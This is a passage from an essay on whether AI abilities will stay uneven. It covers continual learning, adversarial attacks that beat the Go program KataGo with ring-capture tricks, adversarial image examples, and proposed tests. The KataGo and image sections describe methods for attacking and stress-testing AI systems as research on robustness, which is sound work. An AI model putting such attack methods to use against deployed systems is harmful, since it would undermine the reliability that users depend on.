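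Copies of a model could also pool their experience, which Patel thinks would have enormous effects. A person who plans 20 events a year finds out 20 times whether a plan worked, while 10,000 copies doing the same job would find out 200,000 times. Slow feedback would therefore hold them back much less than it holds back a person.

The MIT results offer a little evidence on whether pooling could work. When the model learned 200 passages together, it answered 43.8% of the questions, slightly less than the 47.0% it answered when it learned one passage at a time. The researchers think the lessons interfered with one another a little. When the model learned passages one after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. So it may be better to collect what all the copies have learned and retrain the model on everything at once. In the scenario *AI 2027*, companies do this every week, and later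 every day. A test on 200 short passages can't show whether this would work with lessons from a million different workplaces.

### One model or many specialists

Copies of a model could pool what they learn on the job only if customers agreed to share it, and many will refuse. A law firm can't let a rival's copy learn from its clients' files. The firm's own copy would have to learn alone, and might become more specialised the longer it worked there.

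The piece in Mint presents this as a benefit. It compares today's models to Swiss Army knives, which have many tools that any one user will never need. A model that learns continually could start with basic skills and learn from every opinion the firm writes and every correction a partner makes, while its irrelevant abilities fade. The piece also warns that the model might lose its safety training in the process. It gives no measurements to support these claims.

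The prediction is plausible given what we know about forgetting. It also fits Sutskever's description of a future superintelligence as a very eager 15-year-old who knows little and goes off to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. But nobody seems to have published broad tests of a model's abilities before and after months of work in one job, so the size of the effect is unknown, and adapters and replay might keep it small.

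Specialisation would make each copy more jagged, but not necessarily the company's service. Suppose two copies start one standard deviation above the average person in both law and medicine. After a year, one has reached +3 in law and dropped to 0 in medicine, and the other has done the reverse. The jaggedness index of each copy has risen from 0 to 1.5. But a customer whose questions always go to the right copy gets +3 in both fields, so for that customer the index is still 0.

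People specialise too, and it is normal for a good lawyer to have forgotten her chemistry. A machine whose strengths depended on its experience would in one way be more like us than today's models, whose strengths depend on what their developers trained them on. But the lawyer still has to cook, read timetables and get on with her neighbours, so she keeps practising ordinary skills. A copy that only read contracts would get no such practice. To preserve its ordinary abilities, its owner would have to keep training it in skills the firm never uses, and pay for the extra computing.

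## Blind spots in systems that beat the best humans

KataGo, an open-source Go program, is an even narrower specialist than a model that only reads contracts. The best professionals almost never beat it without a handicap. According to KataGo's website, volunteers had generated more than 106 million games to train it by the autumn of 2026. Despite this training, researchers have found positions that KataGo misplays and that an amateur would handle correctly. These failures matter to the dispute about jaggedness because a general lack of skill can't explain them.

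### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player removes a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo combines a neural network with search. For any position, the network gives each possible move a probability and estimates the chance of winning. The search uses these numbers to look ahead, building a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step is called a visit. On KataGo's own turns in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest value of

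V + α × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

V is the average estimated chance of winning across the positions already examined after that move, and P is the probability the network gave the move. N counts the visits so far to all the moves at that point, n counts the visits to this move, and α sets how much the search explores. On the opponent's turns, the search uses a similar method to find the move that is worst for KataGo. The more visits a move has received by the end of the search, the more likely KataGo is to play it.

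Suppose α is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. Move A has had 80 visits, with V = 0.55 and P = 0.7, so its value is about 0.64. Move B has had only 4, with V = 0.50 and P = 0.1, but its value is 0.70, so the search visits B next. If the network had given B a probability of 0.01, its value would be 0.52, and the search would not return to B until it had made many more visits. Search can therefore correct the network's mistakes, but slowly, because it uses the same network to choose which moves to explore and to evaluate each position.

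KataGo learns by playing against itself. After each game, training adjusts its network to predict the winner and the moves that the search preferred. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

### An opponent that plays badly and wins

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a copy of KataGo with fixed weights and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it predicted the replies by querying KataGo's network, but it had no access to the network's weights. Because the program started from random weights and would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength, the team trained it first against an early, weak version of KataGo, then against later ones, and then gradually gave KataGo more search.

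The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search. The team blocked the trick with a hand-written rule about passing and trained a new attacker.

The second attacker, which found a more serious weakness, lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's, then surrounds the ring and captures all of it. A human player can easily see that KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside first. But KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before it loses the ring.

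| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than any person. At 10 million, it needs more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer, yet this roughly 2,400-fold increase in search reduced the attacker's win rate by only 25 percentage points. The researchers also took five games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, returned to the last position in each that it could still have won, and gave it a billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five.

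The attacker is a poor player, even though it can beat KataGo, which can beat practically everyone else. A Go novice on the team beat the attacker, and it ranked at about a novice's level on a public server.

People can learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest program on the server. Pelrine also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically any opponent. Other players have since used the trick against several other leading Go programs.

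### Three attempted repairs

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The table gives the results for attackers that used rings.

| Defence | Attacker's win rate, 4,096 visits | Attacker's win rate, 65,536 visits | Attacker's training, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions | 75% | 56% | 9% |
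| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| A different kind of network | not given | 78% | 467% |

KataGo's developer, David Wu, introduced the first defence in December 2022. He started a small share of KataGo's practice games from ring positions, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a per cent. KataGo soon learned to beat the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

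KataGo also has an unrelated weakness. In certain positions, it gives away two stones for nothing, then can't take a stone back because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. An attacker using this trick won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

For the second defence, the team trained a defender against an attacker, trained a new attacker against the improved defender, and repeated this nine times. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers but often lost to the next one. Still, the training made it harder to exploit. A separately trained attacker won 81% of its games when the defender used 512 search visits per move, but only 4% when it used 4,096.

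The third defence tested whether the weakness came from the type of network KataGo then used. This was a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local way of judging groups that fails on large ones. The team trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached about the level of top professionals, which the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, calls "just shy of superhuman", but it also lost to a ring attack.

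That attacker had received far more training than the defender, so beating the new program may take a lot of compute. But the result does show that convolutional networks aren't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore positions that neither side would choose to create. Bhatia's puzzle network failed on nearly solved boards for a similar reason.

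Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect machines to fail in strange places because their architecture differs from ours. In Go, however, changing the architecture did not remove the strange failure, which points to training as the cause. Networks can also learn these positions. KataGo learned to handle each particular ring after training on it, and in the passing trick, the attacker's network, which was of the same general kind, predicted the results almost perfectly.

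KataGo failed to learn a general defense against rings of stones. Tseng and colleagues report that the rings look only subtly different to a person and are about equally hard to defend against, yet a network trained on some of them still misjudged others. Ilya Sutskever described the same difficulty in language models, where each correction fixes too few cases.

### KataGo in 2026

In July 2026 KataGo's developers released the first official version that supports transformers. They describe these networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones, and began using them for self-play in late August. KataGo's update log has no mention of rings, and nobody seems to have published a test of the new networks against them. The earlier transformer's defeat is a reason to doubt that the new design alone fixes the problem, but that program was trained much less thoroughly.

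Also in July, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won a three-game match against KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone advantage in each game. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he had studied the program for months, and that some analysts had thought he might need as many as six stones. He won the last game by playing calmly for territory, and said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

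Another weakness Shin noticed is that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. A program gains little by playing for a blunder when it trains against an equal, but against a person a risky move might be its best chance.

The two handicaps roughly show how uneven KataGo's play can be. The best player in the world needed a two-stone handicap to win a match by ordinary means, while Pelrine could give the program a nine-stone handicap and still win with a ring. They faced different versions of KataGo, so the two numbers can't simply be added, but few human players are likely to have a weakness worth that many stones.

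### Pictures that fool a machine

Image-recognition networks have blind spots too. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues described how to alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, but a network misidentifies the object. Their altered photographs were the first widely known adversarial examples in deep learning.

A simplified calculation shows how such small changes can matter. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours consists of about 150,000 numbers, each from 0 to 255. Suppose a dog detector multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001, adds up the results and labels the photograph "dog" if the total is above zero. If a photograph scores 50, lowering every number with a positive weight by 1 and raising every number with a negative weight by 1 reduces the total by 150, to −100. No person would notice the change. If each number instead went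 up or down by 1 at random, the changes would mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by only about 0.4. Real networks do more than add, but their response to very small changes is close enough to this for the same method to work.

Researchers disagree about what adversarial examples show. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who wrote in 2015 that networks had built a "Potemkin village" that looks convincing on ordinary pictures but has no real concepts behind it. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues answered that the networks were responding to real features that people can't see.

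Ilyas's team altered photographs so that a network mistook each for something else, such as a dog for a cat, then relabelled them to match the network's mistakes. The labels looked wrong to people, but a new network trained only on these pictures recognised unaltered photographs fairly well. The invisible patterns in the altered photographs must therefore carry real information about cats and dogs.

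Both sides have a point, because a pattern can be informative without being reliable. Faint textures may well distinguish cats from dogs in unaltered photographs. But someone who wants to fool the network can add those textures invisibly, whereas everyone would notice a dog's muzzle on a cat. Developers also have a reason to let networks keep using features people can't see, since ignoring them all would discard useful evidence.

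In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Oriented Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues studied whether larger networks and more data would stop altered pictures from fooling image classifiers. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, and trained networks on altered pictures. The best networks get nearly all the ordinary pictures right. The team's best network got 74% right when the pictures were altered to fool it, three points more than the previous record. They predicted that this accuracy would rise slowly with scale and level off at about 90%, and that getting far beyond 74% by scale alone would be impractical.

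They then showed some of the altered pictures to people and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some alterations had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. The remaining human advantage on this test was therefore about 16 points rather than 26. The prediction slightly supports both sides, since it implies that machines could in principle reach the human level, but the resources required favour the moderate lasting view unless somebody finds a better method. It rests on only one set of tiny pictures and a small human study.

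### From blind spots to lasting unevenness

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should be one of the easiest places to remove such failures. The programs are far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the programs already train by playing against an opponent. If developers can't make a program reliable there, they argue, doing so in open-ended work will probably be harder. A supporter of the lasting view can add that the programs' average ability kept rising while they still failed in ways an amateur would avoid.

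Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable, and a program that learns only by playing itself is exposed to much less variety than one that learns from the recorded experience of millions of people. They also mention training methods that may leave fewer blind spots, such as playing against a population of different opponents or using the methods behind strong poker programs.

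The argument also draws conclusions about abilities in general from worst cases. Suppose a dangerous ring arises by accident in one game in 100,000 and KataGo always loses those games. KataGo would then lose 0.001% of its ordinary games because of this weakness, but it loses 97% of its games against the attacker. Professionals and enthusiasts used KataGo for years, and as far as Wang's team knew, nobody exploited the flaw. It would barely show in a jaggedness index that listed Go as a single task, but it would appear as a deep gap in one that listed "judging ring-shaped groups" separately. Which index describes the system better depends on whether someone will try to make it fail.

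The comparison with people is also unequal, because the attacker could practise any number of times against the same KataGo, which did not learn from one game to the next. Nobody can copy a professional, wipe her memory after every game and try millions of strategies on her. If that were possible, some of those strategies would probably beat her repeatedly.

Part of this inequality is a real difference in ability, though, because a professional who lost one ring would be on her guard in the next game, while KataGo's weights stay fixed until someone trains it again. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it, which would give it some of the professional's ability to adapt. But software will probably remain easy to copy, so even if people and machines had equally many blind spots, attackers would find more of the machines'.

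Tseng and colleagues also propose calling a system human-robust if no person of ordinary skill, put in charge at the right moments and without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately do much better. Applying this standard doesn't require anyone to search for human weaknesses. All the Go programs they tested fail it, since an amateur could stop the attacks almost every time. But the standard doesn't consider how much a system could improve on a person's play. If KataGo took over from a professional at the right moments, it would also do much better, and far more often. The experiments therefore show that KataGo makes mistakes people don't make, but not that it makes more mistakes than people do.

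People have blind spots too, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel give optical illusions as an example. Nobody takes these as proof that people lack general intelligence, however silly the mistakes might look to a creature that didn't share them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines seem different in length, even after the viewer has measured them. But the viewer can trust the ruler and act on what it shows. KataGo has no such separate check, because its search relies on the same network that misjudges the ring.

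Some adversarial pictures even mislead people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed and colleagues added patterns to photographs to fool several networks at once. They then showed the photographs to people for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog. People made more mistakes on these photographs than on ones with the same pattern added upside down, so the pattern itself must have misled them, not just the loss of picture quality.

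This suggests that human vision at a glance shares some of the networks' weaknesses, and that people avoid most such errors by looking longer. Searching longer also helps KataGo. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had made the losing mistake against an earlier version of their attacker. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But after training against deeper search, the attacker began to set traps that took more moves to close.

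The Go results therefore count against the idea that machines will make the same mistakes as people once they are good enough. They also give some support to the moderate lasting view, because one known weakness survived almost a year and a half of training against it. They give little support to the strong form, because the developers devoted less than 1% of KataGo's practice games to the problem and every fixed attack was easy to defend against.

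In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely, so a way to find them with less computing could make a big difference. Attackers could use the same method, but a developer could use it first, before releasing the program.

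## Observations that would tell the two views apart

Both views of jaggedness are consistent with KataGo's victories over professionals and its losses to ring attacks. If a model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis before any car could drive itself everywhere, neither side would have to change its mind. Even a machine better than people at everything wouldn't settle the dispute, because Toner accepts that outcome in the long run and still thinks jaggedness may well continue.

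The date of an observation can matter as much as its content. Coey imagines an AI that knows only what physicists knew in 1904 and reproduces Einstein's discoveries of 1905, but is still worse than the best human at selling business software. Such a machine would fit either view in 2030, but in 2060 it would be hard to reconcile with the view that jaggedness is a passing stage.

Both sides therefore need to agree on a date and some numbers before anyone sees the results. For example, supporters of the transient view could predict that by 2046 the best general system will fail at easy everyday tasks no more often than an ordinary adult, and that the spread of its abilities will be less than half that of today's best system. Supporters of the moderate lasting view could predict that neither will happen. If only one happened, each side would have been partly right.

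Nobody seems to have published a dated forecast of this kind. Existing forecasts mostly concern what AI will do at its best. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that forecasters still expected a proof in 2035 a week before one was announced. They badly underestimated how fast AI's strongest abilities would improve, but their error is not evidence about its weakest ones. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything "you can definitely test". If he is right, abilities that are hard to test could fall further behind.

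### Seven tests

The two views predict different results for each test below. "Lasting" refers to the moderate form.

| Test | Transient view predicts | Lasting view predicts | What could mislead | Present data lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread: score each generation of models on the same open-ended tasks, without clipping | It shrinks | It holds steady or grows | Tests with a top score; switching between differences and ratios | Slightly to lasting |
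| Easy tasks: draw a random sample from a fixed, secret pool | Failures fall to the adult rate | Failures level off above it | Leaked questions; small samples | To transient, on weak data |
| Repair: train on one failure, then test variants kept out of training | Most variants come right | Only close variants do | Developers who also train on the variants | To lasting in Go; unclear elsewhere |
| Shared mistakes: measure error consistency with people at equal accuracy | It approaches the level between two people | It stays well below | Near-perfect scores; faulty answer keys | To lasting in vision; little data on language |
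| Search: record the effort needed to find a failure | It rises to the effort needed with people | It stays much lower | Machines are easier to copy and retest | To lasting in Go |
| Prediction: have people guess where a model fails | They do as well as when guessing about a person | They keep doing worse | Guessers who have read about the failures | No good data |
| Continual learning: switch it on in one of two identical copies | The weakest abilities gain most | Strong abilities gain as much or more | Extra computing; a better harness | No data |

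The last column is only a rough guide, because nobody has run any of these tests in full.

### Why lists of blunders can't show a trend

Lists of a model's silliest mistakes show that failures exist, but not whether they are becoming rarer. Suppose people give a model a million easy tasks and it fails at 0.1% of them, or 1,000. A successor that fails a tenth as often would still fail at 100. If a critic publishes the 20 silliest mistakes of each model, the two lists will be equally long and may look equally bad.

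Benchmarks have the same problem if researchers build them from questions that models get wrong. Suppose a team builds a benchmark from 500 of the first model's 1,000 failures, so that model scores 0% on it. If the successor's 100 failures are all among the original 1,000, about 50 of them will be in the benchmark, and the successor will score about 90%. The team then builds a new benchmark from the successor's 100 failures, and the successor scores 0% on it. Anyone who compares only the two starting scores will see no progress, though the success rate on easy tasks has risen from 99.9% to 99.99%.

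Choosing test questions because a model failed them can also exaggerate progress. Suppose a model has a random 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. A researcher asks each question once and keeps the 500 or so that the model got wrong. If the researcher asks the same model those questions again, it will get about 250 right, so its score will rise from 0% to about 50% even though the model hasn't improved.

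Scores on Google DeepMind's new test of reliability on simple questions could fall even if the models do not change. According to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, the test has 544 elementary questions across 20 basic abilities, and leading models have made "significant progress" on it in six months. To keep the test up to date, Google is holding a contest, open until 15 December, for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Adding those questions would lower the scores, so anyone looking for a trend should use only the original 544.

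News coverage also selects successes. If AI systems try 1,000 open problems and solve seven, the public hears about the seven. Yudkowsky raises this concern about earlier results in mathematics, where one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it. He argues that the Riemann hypothesis was different because people had named it in advance as the result to watch for. Critics can also name weaknesses in advance. Yann LeCun has publicly pointed to the lack of a car that can drive anywhere and of a robot with the untrained skills of an eight-year-old. Whether machines manage these will be more informative than any blunder found later.

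### Drawing easy tasks at random

Random sampling avoids the selection problem. Researchers could ask several thousand adults to record what they did on an ordinary day, keep the tasks that at least 95% of a second group get right, and store the collection privately. They would test each new model on a fresh sample, then retire those questions because they would have passed through the developer's computers.

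The samples would have to be large. A model that fails 0.1% of easy questions would answer 544 random ones without a mistake 58% of the time, and a successor ten times better would do so 95% of the time, so a sample of that size would often fail to tell them apart. With 10,000 questions, the older model would fail about ten on average and the newer one about one. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than 0.01% of the time, researchers would need about 30,000 questions without a failure. This helps explain why researchers prefer questions they already know to be troublesome.

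Adults would have to answer the same questions, because they make mistakes too. If adults fail 1% of the time and the model fails 0.1% of the time, the model has caught up by this measure, even if no adult would make the few mistakes it does.

Some failures also do more harm than others. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan was asked what might happen in 2025 to suggest that skills were transferring between tasks much better than expected. He replied that the harm done by errors explained many of the differences between where AI agents worked and where they didn't. He found tools that write research reports more useful than an agent that shops on the web, whose mistakes can be costly. A test that counts all failures equally could therefore show a model's abilities becoming more even while the model remained unsafe to trust with purchases.

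### Differences and ratios

Whether the spread of abilities is shrinking can depend on how it is measured. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares a model's knowledge to a bridge whose pylons are tasks the model can do correctly. Between pylons, the model has to work from the nearest tasks it knows, so long spans are dangerous. In the paper's example, spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate. The average span is 5 metres, but a walker covers 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. Users therefore run into a model's gaps more often than the average gap would suggest.

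Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The difference between them falls from 6 metres to 3, but the long span is still four times as long as the short one. Gans proves a general version of this result. If the known tasks are scattered at random, the standard deviation of the gaps equals their average length, however many tasks the model knows. Such growth would therefore look like evening out if we measured differences, but like lasting jaggedness if we measured ratios.

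Unevenness measured as a ratio can last long after it has stopped mattering to a particular user. A walker who is safe on any span shorter than 6 metres couldn't trust the long spans of the old bridge, but she can walk anywhere on the new one because all its spans are shorter than that.

Gans's result also depends on new knowledge arriving at random. If engineers instead put both new pylons in every ten metres into the long span, there would be one span of 2 metres and three of about 2.7, and the ratio would fall from 4 to about 1.3. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) proposes a test of how much this matters in real models. Researchers would record how training effort is divided among abilities early on, then check whether that division predicts later jaggedness better than the model's scale does. If it did, how far abilities even out would depend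 largely on developers' choices.

A developer could run a quicker check on a single model by scoring it before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to see whether its scores become more spread out. Morris and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may make a model's abilities more uneven, while more or different pretraining data may even them out.

The evidence from successive models is still thin. The spread of scores across ten abilities grew slightly from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while the spread across two tests shrank between two Gemini models. Both comparisons used scores with a ceiling, and telling the two views apart requires scores without one.

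### Whether a repair spreads

In August 2024 François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued that language models' apparent progress in some of their weak areas came from superficial, brittle fixes, according to *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*. To test this, researchers could take a task that a model fails and write several hundred variants, ranging from a change of names to a completely different setting. They could then train the model on a few variants and measure how many of the others it gets right. If fixes are superficial, the benefit will disappear quickly as the variants become less similar to the ones used in training. If the unevenness is a passing stage, the benefit should extend to more distant variants with each generation of models.

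A high score on a well-known test can't replace this experiment, because targeted training can raise a score a long way without producing broad ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network of only 75 million weights that solved about 76% of the first version's public test puzzles, with two attempts at each. Training it and producing the answers took a little over four hours on one chip. The network was trained from scratch on ARC data alone, so it couldn't write an email or explain a joke. It got about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, though part of the drop reflects difficulty, since the second version is harder for other models too.

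However, repairing one failure could also fix many others if they share a hidden cause. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) studies this in an artificial task with two known steps. A network sees a board of records, from which it can work out five sums. To predict the next board, it needs one of those sums and a piece of information carried over from earlier boards. Networks that learned to make the prediction also learned to work out the sums, but unevenly, and this accounted for part of the unevenness in their predictions. Fixing the sums should therefore prevent many wrong predictions, though not all of them. Researchers rarely know the intermediate steps in a commercial model, so they would have to infer a common cause from how many other failures a repair fixes.

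### Finding failures and predicting them

If a model fails at 0.1% of easy tasks, someone who picks tasks at random will need about 1,000 attempts to find a failure. A skilled tester may need only 20, which would mean that the failures cluster in places people can learn to recognise. Researchers could track both numbers from one generation of models to the next. If only the number for random testing rises, ordinary use is becoming safer while the blind spots remain easy to find. Something similar has happened in Go, where an attacker with about a quarter of a program's training could still beat it after nine rounds of defensive training.

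Google's contest could provide a series of such measurements if it ran every year under the same rules and entrants recorded how long they searched. The testers should also look for easy questions that trip up adults, because good trick questions exist for people too.

People and models must be equally accurate before researchers can compare which mistakes they share. Researchers could give people more time, or the model less, until both score about 75% on the same questions. The restricted model would differ slightly from the one customers use, but its mistakes would be comparable with people's. A rise in error consistency would be evidence that machines are becoming more like people, but it would be little evidence of whether they are catching up. Someone could therefore expect machines to overtake people everywhere and still expect error consistency to stay low.

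Another sign of jaggedness is that people can't tell where a model will fail. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes the experiment behind the phrase "jagged frontier", in which 758 consultants worked with a model. The model greatly improved their work on a task within its abilities, but on a comparable task beyond them, the consultants who used it did worse. Presumably many of them didn't realise that the second task was beyond the model. But the experiment was in 2023, and the paper recommends that researchers retest any finding of inability on each new model.

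A test of how well people can predict a model's failures should use pairs of tasks. If people judged single tasks and the model was right 99.9% of the time, someone who always predicted success would score 99.9% without knowing anything about its weak spots. Researchers could instead show people one task that the model got right and one that it got wrong, and ask which was which. Guessing would then score 50% on average, however rare the failures were. The same people would also do this with a stranger's answers. If they eventually did equally well with the model, its failures would have become about as predictable as a stranger's.

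Experience with a model might not teach people much about which tasks it does reliably. Gans argues that users learn this slowly if there are many kinds of task and reliability changes abruptly between them. Software might learn it faster. Coey points out that an AI that could predict when to use AI would be valuable, because it could pass the other tasks to a person. The model would still be as jagged as before, but its failures would do less harm.

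### Switching on continual learning

Alexandr Wang of Meta thinks that models needed domain knowledge, context and know-how to succeed in other fields, and that "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. Continual learning could test this claim. If he is right, a model that could pick up such knowledge at work should improve most in the jobs where models are now weakest.

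Researchers could put two identical copies of a model to work for six months in the same jobs, such as programming, event planning and managing grants, with only one copy able to learn permanently. They would test both copies before and after on the full list of abilities, including ones that none of the jobs used, in case the learning copy had forgotten something. The copy that can't learn should get the same amount of computing, perhaps to reason for longer, since extra computing alone might raise the learning copy's scores. By adding a third copy that could only keep written notes, researchers could see whether changing the weights adds anything.

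If the learning copy gained mainly in programming, missing experience would be a poor explanation of jaggedness, and feedback would be a better one.

### Harnesses and human baselines

A change of harness can look like a change in the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points higher on the ARC-AGI-3 games with OpenAI's features than with ARC Prize's standard harness, even though the standard harness also lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. If researchers had tested an older model with the standard harness and a newer one with OpenAI's features, they could have mistaken those 37 points for progress between generations. Using one harness for every model avoids this, but a harness designed for old models may hold back new ones. Researchers should therefore report two series of scores, one with a fixed harness and one with the best available.

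Human baselines can shift too. Morris and colleagues compare models with people who have no tools, and acknowledge that in practice both usually have tools. A baseline of people with calculators and search engines would be more realistic. But if those people could also use the latest AI model, the baseline would rise with every new release, and the model could never get far ahead. The two sides would have to agree in advance on which tools people may use and keep to that list for twenty years.

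### Whether the strong form can be refuted

A machine that matched the human pattern of abilities across an agreed list of tasks would refute the strong form of the lasting view and confirm the version of the transient view that sets no date. Until such a machine appears, no result can decide between these two claims, because however many uneven machines are built, a matching one could still come later.

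Without an agreed list, even such a machine wouldn't end the argument. Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict that "even the most capable systems will sometimes fail in seemingly obvious tasks". They don't say how often or at which tasks, so a supporter can always reply that nobody has found the failure yet. They also say that every intelligent system, including people, has blind spots. To distinguish machines from people, they would have to predict that machines will have more or worse blind spots.

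Supporters of the transient view can protect their claim from counterevidence in a similar way. Morris and colleagues describe, but don't share, the view that a sufficiently advanced system will "by definition" be able to teach itself whatever it is bad at. If a system with uneven abilities is by definition not advanced enough, no such system can count against that view.

The reasons people give for the strong form are easier to test than the claim itself. A common one is that evolution shaped human abilities, so machines should struggle with the skills that evolution rewarded in our ancestors. Coey objects that AI has steadily matched or surpassed people at several of these skills, including recognising faces, producing language and working out what others think. Manual skill still fits the explanation, but the overall record counts against it.

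Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely more on architecture and expect people to stay ahead at some things as long as machines are built differently. Researchers can test this by changing a system's architecture while keeping its training the same, then doing the reverse, and comparing how much each change affects the pattern of failures. In image recognition, training has generally mattered more than architecture, and Go programs with two different architectures both lost to ring attacks. If general AI systems behaved the same way, developers could change the pattern of failures by changing the training, and the strong form would need a different argument.
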